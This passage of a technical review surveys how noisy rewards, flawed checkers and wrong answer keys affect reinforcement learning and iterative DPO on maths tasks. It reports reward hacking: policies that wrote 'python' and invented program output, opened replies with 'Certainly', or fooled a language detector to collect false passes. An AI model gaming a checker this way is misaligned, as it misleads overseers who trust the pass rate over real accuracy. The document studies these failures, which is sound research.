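Noise tolerance also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 do not carry over to Llama or OLMo. One suspected cause is that Qwen's training text included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.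 *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that contamination isn't the whole explanation, and that a model tolerates noisy rewards on tasks it already handles well. Noise tests for preference training can therefore mislead, because a policy that needs only a little training to show what it already knows will look robust under almost any labels.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Random errors give the policy nothing to imitate. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that depend on what a response contains. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four responses per question and 500 steps. A program can check such sums perfectly, and it can generate new ones without limit, so the policy never saw the same question twice. The researchers then added one flaw at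 a time to the checker. These are the accuracies of the trained models on 500 new sums:

| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
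| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. One is a delay, in which accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the result without added errors. This is mostly what happened with random errors and with the rejected format, which the policy stopped using before learning normally. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo inserted repeated words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

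In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls too early. When the checker accepted near misses, the false-positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then received the same reward, so the policy had almost nothing left to learn from. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the policy opened its responses with the word and otherwise reasoned as before. Untrained Qwen scored 20.6% at the sampling temperature used in training but 53.3% at a lower one, so part of the rise to 64.3% may reflect less random sampling rather than better arithmetic.

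In a collapse, accuracy falls. With "python" as the trigger, the policy wrote a short program instead of a normal solution, could not run it, and made up the output. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

Accuracy collapsed because the false positives all rewarded the same behaviour, which replaced the behaviour that produced correct answers. The theory of random errors would not have predicted this. The flawed checker accepted every correct answer, so δ was zero and J = 1 − ε could never become negative. Under that theory, learning should at worst have stopped.

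To explain why triggers differ, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, under accurate marks, of the responses that contain it. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so correct ones have an advantage of 1 and incorrect ones −1. If three of the four responses containing the trigger phrase are correct, its conditional advantage is 0.5. If only one of the four is correct, the conditional advantage is −0.5. The measure indicates whether the behaviour that comes with the phrase helps or hurts.

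They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the base model's responses. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
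| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and in the "reason step by" run the policy ended up repeating the prompt. A rarer phrase with a similar conditional advantage died out, because training on correct answers made it less frequent before rewards for using it could make it more common. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct solutions, even when they were rare, and led to a plateau.

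The effect of a phrase's starting frequency depends partly on how many responses are sampled per question. A phrase found in 5.9% of responses appears in at least one response for 22% of questions when there are four responses per question, and would appear for 62% with sixteen. Sampling more responses might therefore let a policy discover a trigger it would otherwise miss, but the experiments did not vary the number of responses.

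The effect also depends on how often the trigger works. When "python" earned a false pass only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, training was close to normal. This makes sense if correct answers eventually earn more reward than the trigger.

The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halves the range of wrong answers that pass, but it did more harm than accepting them on both sides, especially to OLMo. This is probably because it trained the policy to miss in one direction. Results also varied with the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so that flaw had no effect on it, but accepting near misses made it collapse for most tolerances. The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

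Using the accurate checker at every tenth step meant that most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

The checker in the "python" experiment never rejects a correct answer, so if it were used to build preference pairs, its wrong pairs would all have two incorrect responses, with "python" only in the winner. If the policy solved a problem 20% of the time and 10% of its incorrect responses contained the word, 29% of winners would be incorrect. Each of these pairs would teach the policy to write "python", so a dataset with no reversed pairs could, in principle, cause a collapse. Egashira and colleagues did not test DPO, where the word could become more common in the data only when the next round's sampling begins.

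### Wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes

Errors can also come from a wrong answer key rather than from chance or a trigger phrase. Earlier work had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much when every stored answer was supposedly wrong as it did with correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined those supposedly wrong labels, which were the same model's answers that a checker had rejected. They sampled 20 and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form.

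Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem. They then used a matcher and a GPT-5 judge to remove labels that agreed with any of these answers. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. A final manual check of 100 judgements found no mistakes.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned set of wrong labels. Compared with training on correct labels, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. When the model had several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

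During training, this policy earned 149% more reward than the one with correct labels, because the labels were answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang describe a loop in which rewards for familiar mistakes make the policy more confident in them and less likely to try anything else. Using random integers as labels did more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. A policy rarely matches a random integer, but these matches may have been so damaging because when only one of 16 responses passes, it has an advantage of 3.9.

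Calculating J separately for each problem helps explain how wrong keys differ from random flips. With a wrong key, every correct response fails, so δ is 1 and J is −ε. The policy can be expected to learn the wrong answer to that problem, and training on the problem again won't correct it. The average J over the whole dataset can still be well above zero.

At similar error rates, however, the "good enough" and "destructive" studies report similar losses:

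| Study | Kind of error | Share corrupted | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Inverted groups | 10% | 0.6 |
| Zhu and Kang | The model's own wrong answers | 10% | 1.5 |
| Lv and colleagues | Flipped questions | 40% | 3.8 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Inverted groups | 40% | 8.4 |
| Zhu and Kang | The model's own wrong answers | 100% | 9.8 |

The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of noisy. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* bases its title on error rates of up to about 30%, and *Noisy Data is Destructive* on 100%. Gupta and Joshi are also right to attribute the conflict to the kind of error, because random flips drawn afresh each time can average out, whereas wrong answer keys teach the model particular mistakes. Neither kind produces the near-total failure that an easily triggered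 false positive can.

Errors in a real dataset also lowered scores. Zhu and Kang corrected the faulty entries in a sample of 600 database questions and trained five large models on the original and corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original version.

How much wrong labels hurt again depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the wrong answer each model gave most often in 96 responses. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the training labels were wrong. Llama models learned to give the wrong answers and did worse on new problems.

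In iterative DPO, a wrong answer key reverses most of the preference pairs for its problem. The GRPO results suggest that this would reduce performance moderately if few keys are wrong. There is little direct evidence apart from one four-round test with a corrupted answer key.

### Reversed labels in preference data

Studies of DPO itself usually add noise more simply, by swapping the winner and the loser in a random fraction q of finished pairs. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume this noise model and design a loss that corrects for it.

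Randomly swapped labels limit the margin that DPO learns between two responses. If the same comparison comes up many times with a share q of its labels reversed, the loss is lowest when the margin is log((1 − q)/q), which is 2.2 for q = 0.1 and 0.4 for q = 0.4. With consistent labels, the margin could grow indefinitely. The policy still prefers the right response as long as q is below one half, but less strongly.

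Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved a guarantee for new comparisons. Their measure of error is the share of unseen pairs for which the policy's implicit reward favours the wrong response. They assume that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each preferred answer, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error stays close to zero until q comes near one half. The number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to

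1 / ( γ² (1 − 2q)² )

where γ measures how tight the clusters are. The factor 1 − 2q has the same role as J. Compared with clean data, keeping the error low takes about 1.6 times as many pairs at q = 0.1, 6 times as many at 0.3 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

Im and Li tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related losses on statements that express a particular attitude or its opposite. Accuracy held up at higher noise rates for the attitude whose two clusters were further apart. The instruction-tuned version separated the clusters more and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both. The model only had to choose between two fixed answers, which is much simpler than writing a solution, and the data did not change during training.

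Experiments on ordinary preference data also show performance falling faster as the noise rate approaches 50%. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), raising the noise rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that swapping 40% of labels lowered DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences from 63.6% to 55.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The original labels probably also contained errors, which would make the true noise rate higher than the added rate.

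*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* also found that three types of noise did similar harm when applied at the same rate. But the experiments with flawed checkers found that the type of error can matter more than its rate. Much of this disagreement probably arises because a policy can learn to trigger a checker's errors more often, while the number of errors in a fixed preference dataset stays the same.

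Random swapping also produces the wrong mix of pairs. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, either because a researcher swaps finished pairs or because the verifier marks 20% of responses wrongly before pairing:

| Source of the errors | Sound pairs | Reversed pairs | Pairs with two correct or two incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping finished pairs | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Wrong marks, α = 0.5 | 64% | 4% | 32% |
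| Wrong marks, α = 0.1 | 30% | 2% | 68% |

When the policy solves half the problems, sound pairs outnumber reversed ones by 60 percentage points, whether the experiment swaps the responses in a pair or corrupts the verifier's marks. On hard problems, corrupting the marks reduces this difference to 28 points, so swapping understates the loss of signal where false positives are most common. Swapping also introduces errors independently, whereas a verifier's errors come in clusters. A more realistic experiment would corrupt the marks before forming the pairs and make some of the errors depend on what the responses contain.

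## Training runs over several rounds

Each round of iterative training starts from a policy already trained on the previous round's mislabeled pairs. These errors compound if wrong responses that pass the checker grow in frequency faster than correct ones. If both grow at the same rate, the errors persist but don't compound.

### A model of repeated rounds

In a hypothetical example, 30% of the policy's responses to a prompt are correct, 3% are wrong but pass the checker, and 67% are wrong and fail. Each round multiplies the probability of every accepted response by e, about 2.72, and then rescales the total to 100%. This update is the exact solution of the optimization problem from which DPO is derived, with a reward of 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, and β = 1. The policy from each round becomes the reference model for the next, so the factors multiply across rounds.

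| Round | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Accepted responses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 3.0% | 67% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 52% | 5.2% | 43% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 71% | 7.1% | 22% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 83% | 8.3% | 9% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 88% | 8.8% | 4% | 9.1% |
| No limit | 91% | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1% |

Wrong and correct responses both triple, and the share of accepted responses that are wrong stays the same. Accuracy rises in every round and stops at 91%. The checker's mistakes permanently keep accuracy nine points below 100% but never make the policy worse. In this model, accuracy rises on every prompt where correct responses pass the checker more often than wrong ones.

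The speed depends on the arbitrary choice of β. With β = 0.1, the factor would be e^10, about 22,000, and one round would be enough. Real training stops far short of the exact solution.

Although the checker does not change, an audit repeated after each round would make it seem to be getting worse. The share of wrong responses it accepts rises from 4% at the start to 71% after four rounds, because training removes the wrong responses it rejects and keeps those it accepts. The same selection may be one reason why test suites accept a larger share of the wrong programs written by stronger models.

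The ceiling exists only because the checker accepts the same wrong responses every round. If it accepted a new random 4% of the wrong responses each round, no wrong response would gain probability for long. Accuracy would be 95% after four rounds and approach 100% with further rounds. Answer matchers and test suites mostly give the same response the same mark every time, so the table is closer to how they behave.

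### What turns persistence into decline

The table treats each response separately, but all prompts share the network's parameters. If the same shortcut earns reward on many prompts, training on each of them strengthens it, while the correct solutions differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the wrong responses that the verifier accepts therefore grow by a factor of e^1.5 (about 4.5) per round instead of e. Accuracy then peaks at 64% in the second and third rounds and falls to 45% by the fifth. The pass rate keeps climbing, from 33% at the start to 99%, so someone monitoring only the pass rate would miss the drop in accuracy.

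The mix of prompts that yield preference pairs can also get worse. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of the original kind of prompt and a harder kind, on which 1% of responses are initially correct, 1% are wrong but accepted, and the rest fail. With eight samples per prompt, the original kind yields a pair 96% of the time at first, and the harder kind 15% of the time. After four rounds, the original kind yields a pair only 25% of the time, because nearly all responses to it now pass, while the harder kind yields one 99% of the time. The share of winners that are wrong rises from 15% to 42% across the dataset, although it has not changed on either kind of prompt. This alone does not lower accuracy in the model, but it gives wrong solutions more influence over whatever the prompts share.

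A checker may also become less accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a reward model for reasoning steps lost accuracy as reinforcement learning changed the policy's responses. The risk is greatest when the policy grades its own responses, since every error it learns then affects its grading in the next round.

As prompts become easier for the policy, a larger share of the losing responses are actually correct, even if the checker stays the same. Suppose the checker rejects a random 5% of correct responses. With the accuracies in the table, the share of losers that are correct rises from 2% to 6%, 14%, 31% and then 55% over four rounds. The increase is smaller if the policy learns to avoid the notation that the checker rejects. Prompts on which the policy has improved also yield fewer pairs, which limits the harm.

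### Runs marked against stored answers

Published runs with an external answer key mostly follow the pattern in the table, with large early gains that shrink later. The model that Pang and colleagues trained started at 55.6% accuracy on GSM8K and reached 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in successive rounds. The gains were 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points, and the last is too small to distinguish from zero on a test of 1,319 problems.

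Pang and colleagues think the shrinking gains point to an upper limit, especially because every round reused the same problems. The shrinking gains are little evidence about verifier errors, since the small model's improvement also slows with a perfect checker. New samples clearly helped. One round of training on twice as many pairs gave 74.8%, while a second round with newly sampled pairs gave 78.0%.

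Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps in each round and chose the best checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training problems. They then retrained with those problems included, stopping at the same number of steps as the chosen checkpoint. This procedure may have hidden a decline within rounds. If accuracy fell late in a round, the retraining would have stopped before the drop, and the next round would not have inherited it.

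Tu and colleagues ran two multi-round experiments on mathematics. In one, a reward model scored every step of each response, and the lowest step score became the response's score. After each round, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, marked about 7,500 new responses from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model on them. The policy's average on four test sets was 62.7% after one round and 65.8% after three. The reward model also got better, rather than worse, at finding wrong steps in a separate benchmark. There was no comparison run with a frozen reward model, so it is unclear how much the retraining contributed to the policy's gains.

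The other experiment, the six-round run marked against stored answers, raised the average on five maths benchmarks from 32.0% to 48.2%. Accuracy had nearly levelled off after three rounds. Tu and colleagues then raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, and to 1.2 for the last round, and report further gains from the more varied responses. The average on five benchmarks outside the training domain, including programming and reading, rose from 46.0% to 51.4%, so the extra rounds did no visible damage there. The maths average is coarse, because one of the 30 AIME problems moves it by 0.7 points.

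These researchers also reversed some of the preferences used to train the reward model, and accuracy fell as they reversed more. That test covered only one round, so it cannot show whether errors compound from round to round.

Rao and colleagues report the only decline among these runs. With N = 16 and uncorrupted keys, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 17.9% before training to 21.5% after the first round, then fell to 20.7% by the fourth. The researchers believe that an improving policy finds more and more wrong solutions that happen to have the right answer. With their method, which adds corrected solutions, the score rose from 19.8% to 22.2% over the same rounds.

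The share of unsound winners may have grown, since harder problems enter as the policy improves, but there is no direct evidence of this because the human audit did not track winners from round to round. The fall is 0.8 points, and overfitting to the larger number of pairs would produce the same pattern.

### A fifth of the answer keys replaced by zero

To test robustness, Rao and colleagues replaced the stored answer with "0" on 20% of the training problems and again ran four rounds of training. The table gives accuracy on the benchmarks, whose answer keys they did not change. The last column is calculated from their published pair counts.

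| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Pairs per round | Pairs with a corrupted key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, N = 2 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 3,722 | 345 (9%) |
| DPO, N = 16 | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 14,823 | 2,248 (15%) |
| Corrected solutions | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 5,317 | 390 (7%) |

Each round draws 40,000 problems, so about 8,000 have a corrupted key. With all keys correct, N = 16 gave 15,719 pairs. In the corrupted run, the problems that keep a correct key should give four fifths of that, or 12,575 pairs. The other 2,248 pairs must come from problems with a corrupted key where some response answered 0. That is 28.1% of the 8,000, the same match rate that Rao and colleagues report. The same calculation for N = 2 gives their figure of 4.3%.

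Sampling more responses produced far more false matches, as probability theory predicts, but the run with N = 16 still finished 6.4 points above the run with N = 2. Rao and colleagues attribute this to "signal starvation", meaning that two samples per problem gave the policy too few useful pairs once some of the keys were wrong.

The results do not support this explanation. Corruption reduced the number of pairs for N = 2 by about an eighth, from 4,221 to 3,722. With correct keys, N = 2 ended at 21.7%, and training on a fixed 5,000 pairs gave about the same result. Losing 500 pairs should not lower the score by nine points. A shortage of pairs should also leave a policy's score roughly unchanged, but this policy ended five points below the untrained model.

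Dilution does not explain the result either. The N = 2 data, which gave the worse result, had about ten pairs with an intact key for every corrupted one, while the N = 16 data had fewer than six.

A more likely cause is that "0" is the same wrong answer on every corrupted problem, so it is a shortcut that many prompts share. The losses with N = 2 accelerated, as in the shortcut calculation, growing from 0.9 points to 2.3 and then 4.1. The run with N = 16 also fell by 1.7 points in its last round and might have kept falling. However, the published match rates are snapshots, and Rao and colleagues do not report how often each policy answered 0 in each round. Chance could also explain the results, which include no measure of spread.

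The proposed method was the only one still improving in the fourth round. It trailed N = 16 in each of the first three rounds, so only the fourth-round comparison supports its advantage under corrupted keys.

### Policies that mark their own work

Drift is clearest when the policy grades its own responses. One way to do this is majority voting, which uses the most common answer among several responses as the answer key. If five of eight responses to the clips problem answer 24, majority voting marks 24 as correct for that step and 72 as wrong.

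He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on about 17,000 maths problems. At first it matched or beat a model trained with the true answers. The measured reward then kept rising while accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell, as did reward accuracy, the share of rewards that agree with the true answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one of these runs fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps. Tuning the settings only delayed the decline, to about 1,000 steps at best.

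Part of such a fall in reward accuracy can happen without any change in the keys. When a policy's wrong answers vary, most of them differ from a wrong majority answer and are still correctly rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which, at the start, only 37% of the majority answers were right but 92% of the rewards were correct. Once the policy settles on a wrong majority answer, every response passes and all the rewards on that problem are wrong. The falling benchmark scores are therefore better evidence of harm than the falling reward accuracy.

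He and colleagues analyse majority voting using the same kind of update as the small model, which multiplies the probability of accepted responses by e^(1/β). They prove that if the majority answer to a problem never changes, the policy converges on that answer. The policy would then be as accurate as its initial majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single response. For the untrained model that Pang and colleagues used, a vote among 32 responses scored 70.7% on GSM8K, against 55.6% for one response.

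The theorem explains why wrong answers persist, but not why accuracy falls below its starting point. For accuracy to fall that far, some majority answers have to change from right to wrong. This must have happened in the worst runs, where reward accuracy fell below 1%, because a problem whose majority answer stayed correct would have kept earning correct rewards.

Experiments on the size of the training set suggest that the changes spread from one problem to another. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training collapsed on sets of 512 or more problems but not on sets of 32 or 128. The results for 32 and 512 problems each held across three random seeds. The policy moved about half as far from the original model on 32 problems as it did on 512.

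In a more extreme test, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The policy became confident in these wrong answers, yet its scores on two competition benchmarks rose. Errors on a few problems seem to affect only those problems, while training on many problems can change the policy's general behaviour.

Model choice also mattered. In an early comparison, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a small Qwen model that had already been trained on written-out solutions kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout.

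Self-marking sometimes works. He and colleagues had the policy judge whether its own answers were correct on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a given number. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one, so the policy's judgements were informative even when its solutions were poor.

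DPO can also drift when the model ranks its own responses. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) sampled five responses per prompt and ranked them by the policy's implicit reward, the change in log-probability relative to the original model. They used the highest-ranked response as the winner and the lowest-ranked as the loser. A response could therefore win because earlier training had made it more likely, whether or not it was correct.

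They started from a Llama-3 model that they had fine-tuned on human-written examples, and trained it for five rounds:

| | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.4% | 78.0% | 77.5% | 75.8% | 64.2% | 59.3% |
| Average of five benchmarks | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |

The weaker Llama-2 declined faster, from an average of 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds. When an external reward model with access to the correct answers did the ranking, Llama-2 rose to 59.4%. Llama-3's average also rose over two rounds with the external reward model, though its GSM8K score fell from 80.8% to 76.0% in the second.

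The rankings were unstable. Wang and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the five responses with its predecessor's. In the earliest comparison, the two models agreed on both the best and the worst response 3% of the time, less than the 5% expected from random rankings. A variant that softens the labels when successive models disagree still scored 82.5% on GSM8K after five rounds. Repeated training on the policy's own responses was therefore not enough to cause the decline, and unreliable labels probably caused it.

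Average scores can hide losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of self-generated rewards in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%. Their average accuracy stayed level or rose because they became more reliable on the problems they could still solve.

### A correct key and a wrong rule

Errors can also spread when the answer key is right. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes short programming tasks and then trains on its own solutions. The method fine-tunes the model on responses that match the key and doesn't train on rejected ones. It uses tasks where one to seven of the eight responses match.

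The researchers first taught the model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". They then compared two sources for the answer key. When the key came from running the model's own program, it contained the same mistake on every task they audited. After three rounds of training with this key, at most 3% of the model's responses were correct on test questions where the two readings give different answers. When a copy of the model without the mistake wrote the program, the figure was between 23% and 58% in four runs. The one run of this kind that continued for six rounds reached 88%.

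In that run, a new mistake spread along with the correction. When the limit was not in the list, the model increasingly counted the next value above it. For example, one response counted 17 among the prices that are at most 16. The share of responses that counted too many items on such lists rose from 7% to 38% after three rounds and 46% after six. With one answer per question, the model got 37 of 50 such lists right before training and 23 after. Overcounting also grew in the other three runs, to between 18% and 24% after three rounds.

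Selecting solutions by their final answer may have taught the new rule, "count up to the nearest value at or above the limit". This rule gives the right answer when the limit is in the list, as it was in nearly every training task. Of the 840 training solutions that Chauhan and colleagues could parse, 11% listed a value above the limit and still reached the right total. However, the limit was also in the list in every example that taught the original mistake, so the new rule may have come from those examples. The experiment did not separate these explanations. A similar wrong rule for remainders of negative numbers appeared in one control run that had no tasks exposing the original error, so final-answer selection on such tasks cannot be the only source of such rules.

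Another planted mistake persisted. The model had learned to count positions from zero, so it took "the second smallest" to mean the third. Because it did this in nearly every response, a correct key rarely matched any of the eight responses to a task, and the task dropped out. In the main six-round run, the mistake's frequency fell only from 100% to 96%.

### Repeated runs and independent scores

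All these studies tested the policy on problems whose answers did not depend on the marks used in training. They differ more in whether they repeated the training itself:

| Study | Training method | Source of the marks | Repeated training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Iterative DPO | Stored answers | None reported |
| Tu and colleagues | Iterative DPO | Reward model or stored answers | None reported |
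| Rao and colleagues, correct keys | Iterative DPO | Stored answers | One training seed named, three test seeds |
| Rao and colleagues, corrupted keys | Iterative DPO | Stored answers, 20% replaced | No spread reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Iterative DPO | The policy itself | None reported |
| He and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Mainly majority votes | Three seeds for three sizes of training set |
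| Chauhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning on matching responses | Executed programs | Two seeds in the main comparisons, some single runs |

The studies that repeated their training runs did not use preference pairs, so the evidence on whether errors compound in iterative DPO comes from single runs, which can be misleading. Two of the runs by Chauhan and colleagues started from the same model and differed only in their seed, but after three rounds 28% of test responses were correct in one and 58% in the other. Benchmark averages usually vary much less than that, but a fall of 0.8 points in one run is still weak evidence that errors compound. The decline Wang and colleagues measured is much harder to attribute to chance, because accuracy fell by 19 points on GSM8K and by at least 7 on each of the other four benchmarks.

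## Loss functions designed for wrong labels

At the start of a round, DPO gives every pair a weight of one half, so correctly and incorrectly labeled pairs count equally. Later, pairs whose labels disagree with the policy get more weight, whether the labels are wrong or the policy hasn't learned them yet. A pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88, about seven times that of a pair with a margin of 2.

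In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gradient came from the most influential 30% of pairs in each batch during a three-epoch DPO run on safety preferences. That share grew, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or fell. The influential pairs weren't necessarily mislabelled, since hard but correctly labelled pairs behave the same way.

A mislabeled pair also affects the model through the log-likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added, which trains it to imitate an incorrect winner regardless of the margin. The losses below change only the DPO term.

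### Corrections for a known reversal rate

Suppose that each label has the same known probability q of being reversed. If m is the margin in favour of the labelled winner, the policy's predicted probability of the observed label is (1 − q)σ(m) + qσ(−m). Training could minimise the negative logarithm of this directly. Chowdhury and colleagues show that conservative DPO, an earlier proposal by Eric Mitchell, minimises a simpler upper bound:

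L_cons = (1 − q) L(w, l) + q L(l, w)

L(w, l) is the ordinary DPO loss for the pair as labelled, and L(l, w) is the loss with the winner and loser swapped. The slope of L_cons with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − q), so the loss is lowest at m = ln((1 − q)/q), which is 1.39 for q = 0.2. The loss rises beyond that margin, so training does not push the policy's preference on any single pair toward certainty.

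Conservative DPO in effect counts the noise twice. If 20% of the labels on a type of comparison are reversed, ordinary DPO settles at a margin of 1.39, because the wrong labels partly offset the right ones. Conservative DPO also softens each label, to a target probability of 0.8 for the response labeled as better. The average target probability for the right response then becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the margin settles at 0.75. The policy still prefers the right response, but less strongly than under ordinary DPO.

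Chowdhury and colleagues' own loss, robust DPO, subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it:

L_rob = [ (1 − q) L(w, l) − q L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2q)

With q = 0.2, the two losses have weights of 1.33 and −0.33. Suppose the policy favours the right response by a margin of 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is right and 1.31 if it is reversed, while the robust loss is −0.02 and 1.65 in those cases. The average of the two robust losses, weighted by their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.31, which is the ordinary loss with a clean label. This equality holds for every margin and every q below one half, so the robust loss is unbiased.

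The robust loss has higher variance than the ordinary loss on noisy labels. For a given comparison, its standard deviation around the clean value is |m|√(q(1 − q))/(1 − 2q), where m is the margin and q is the probability that the label is wrong. This is 0.67 times the margin at q = 0.2 and 2.4 times at q = 0.4, where the variance is 25 times that of the ordinary loss on the same labels.

Robust DPO is also unbiased only on average over correct and reversed versions of the same comparison, and most datasets contain each comparison only once. For a single pair, robust DPO adds q/(1 − 2q) to the ordinary DPO weight. It therefore trains the model in the wrong direction on a reversed pair, as ordinary DPO does, and similar pairs with correct labels must outweigh this error to correct it. The added constant also keeps the weight from falling to zero as the margin grows, so a model that can memorise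 individual pairs can keep lowering the loss by increasing their margins indefinitely.

In practice q is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. They found robust DPO less sensitive to flipped labels than ordinary or conservative DPO on film-review sentiment and on dialogue about helpfulness and harm.

### Giving less weight to contradicted labels

Robust DPO still gives its largest weights to the pairs that the policy contradicts. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reduces the weight when the contradiction is strong. It multiplies the DPO weight by 1 + ασ(m), where α controls how cautious the loss is, and rescales the result so that its maximum is about 1. The table compares weights for q = 0.2 and for α = 14, the value in ROPO's main experiments. Only the relative weights within a row matter, because changing the learning rate can offset their overall scale.

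| Loss | Margin −4 | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Robust DPO | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| ROPO | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The loss in the last row uses the exact probability that conservative DPO approximates. It gives almost no weight to a pair with a margin of −4, which conservative and robust DPO both weight heavily. All margins are zero on the first step of a round, so each loss weights all pairs equally and each correction is equivalent to a change in the learning rate.

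ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For this to work, reversed pairs must have higher losses than sound ones before training has finished. Liang and colleagues prove that ordinary DPO guarantees this only if the policy's preference probabilities are within (1 − 2q)(P − ½) of their final values, where P is the probability that the better response wins a clean comparison. With q = 30% and P = 60%, which is plausible for chat, the limit is 4 percentage points. A maths pair with one right and one wrong answer has P close to 1, which raises the limit to about 20 points. A high loss should therefore be a better sign of a reversed label in mathematics than in chat. In a summarisation test, 34% of the pairs in the highest-loss 20% had reversed labels under ordinary DPO, compared with 60% under ROPO's loss.

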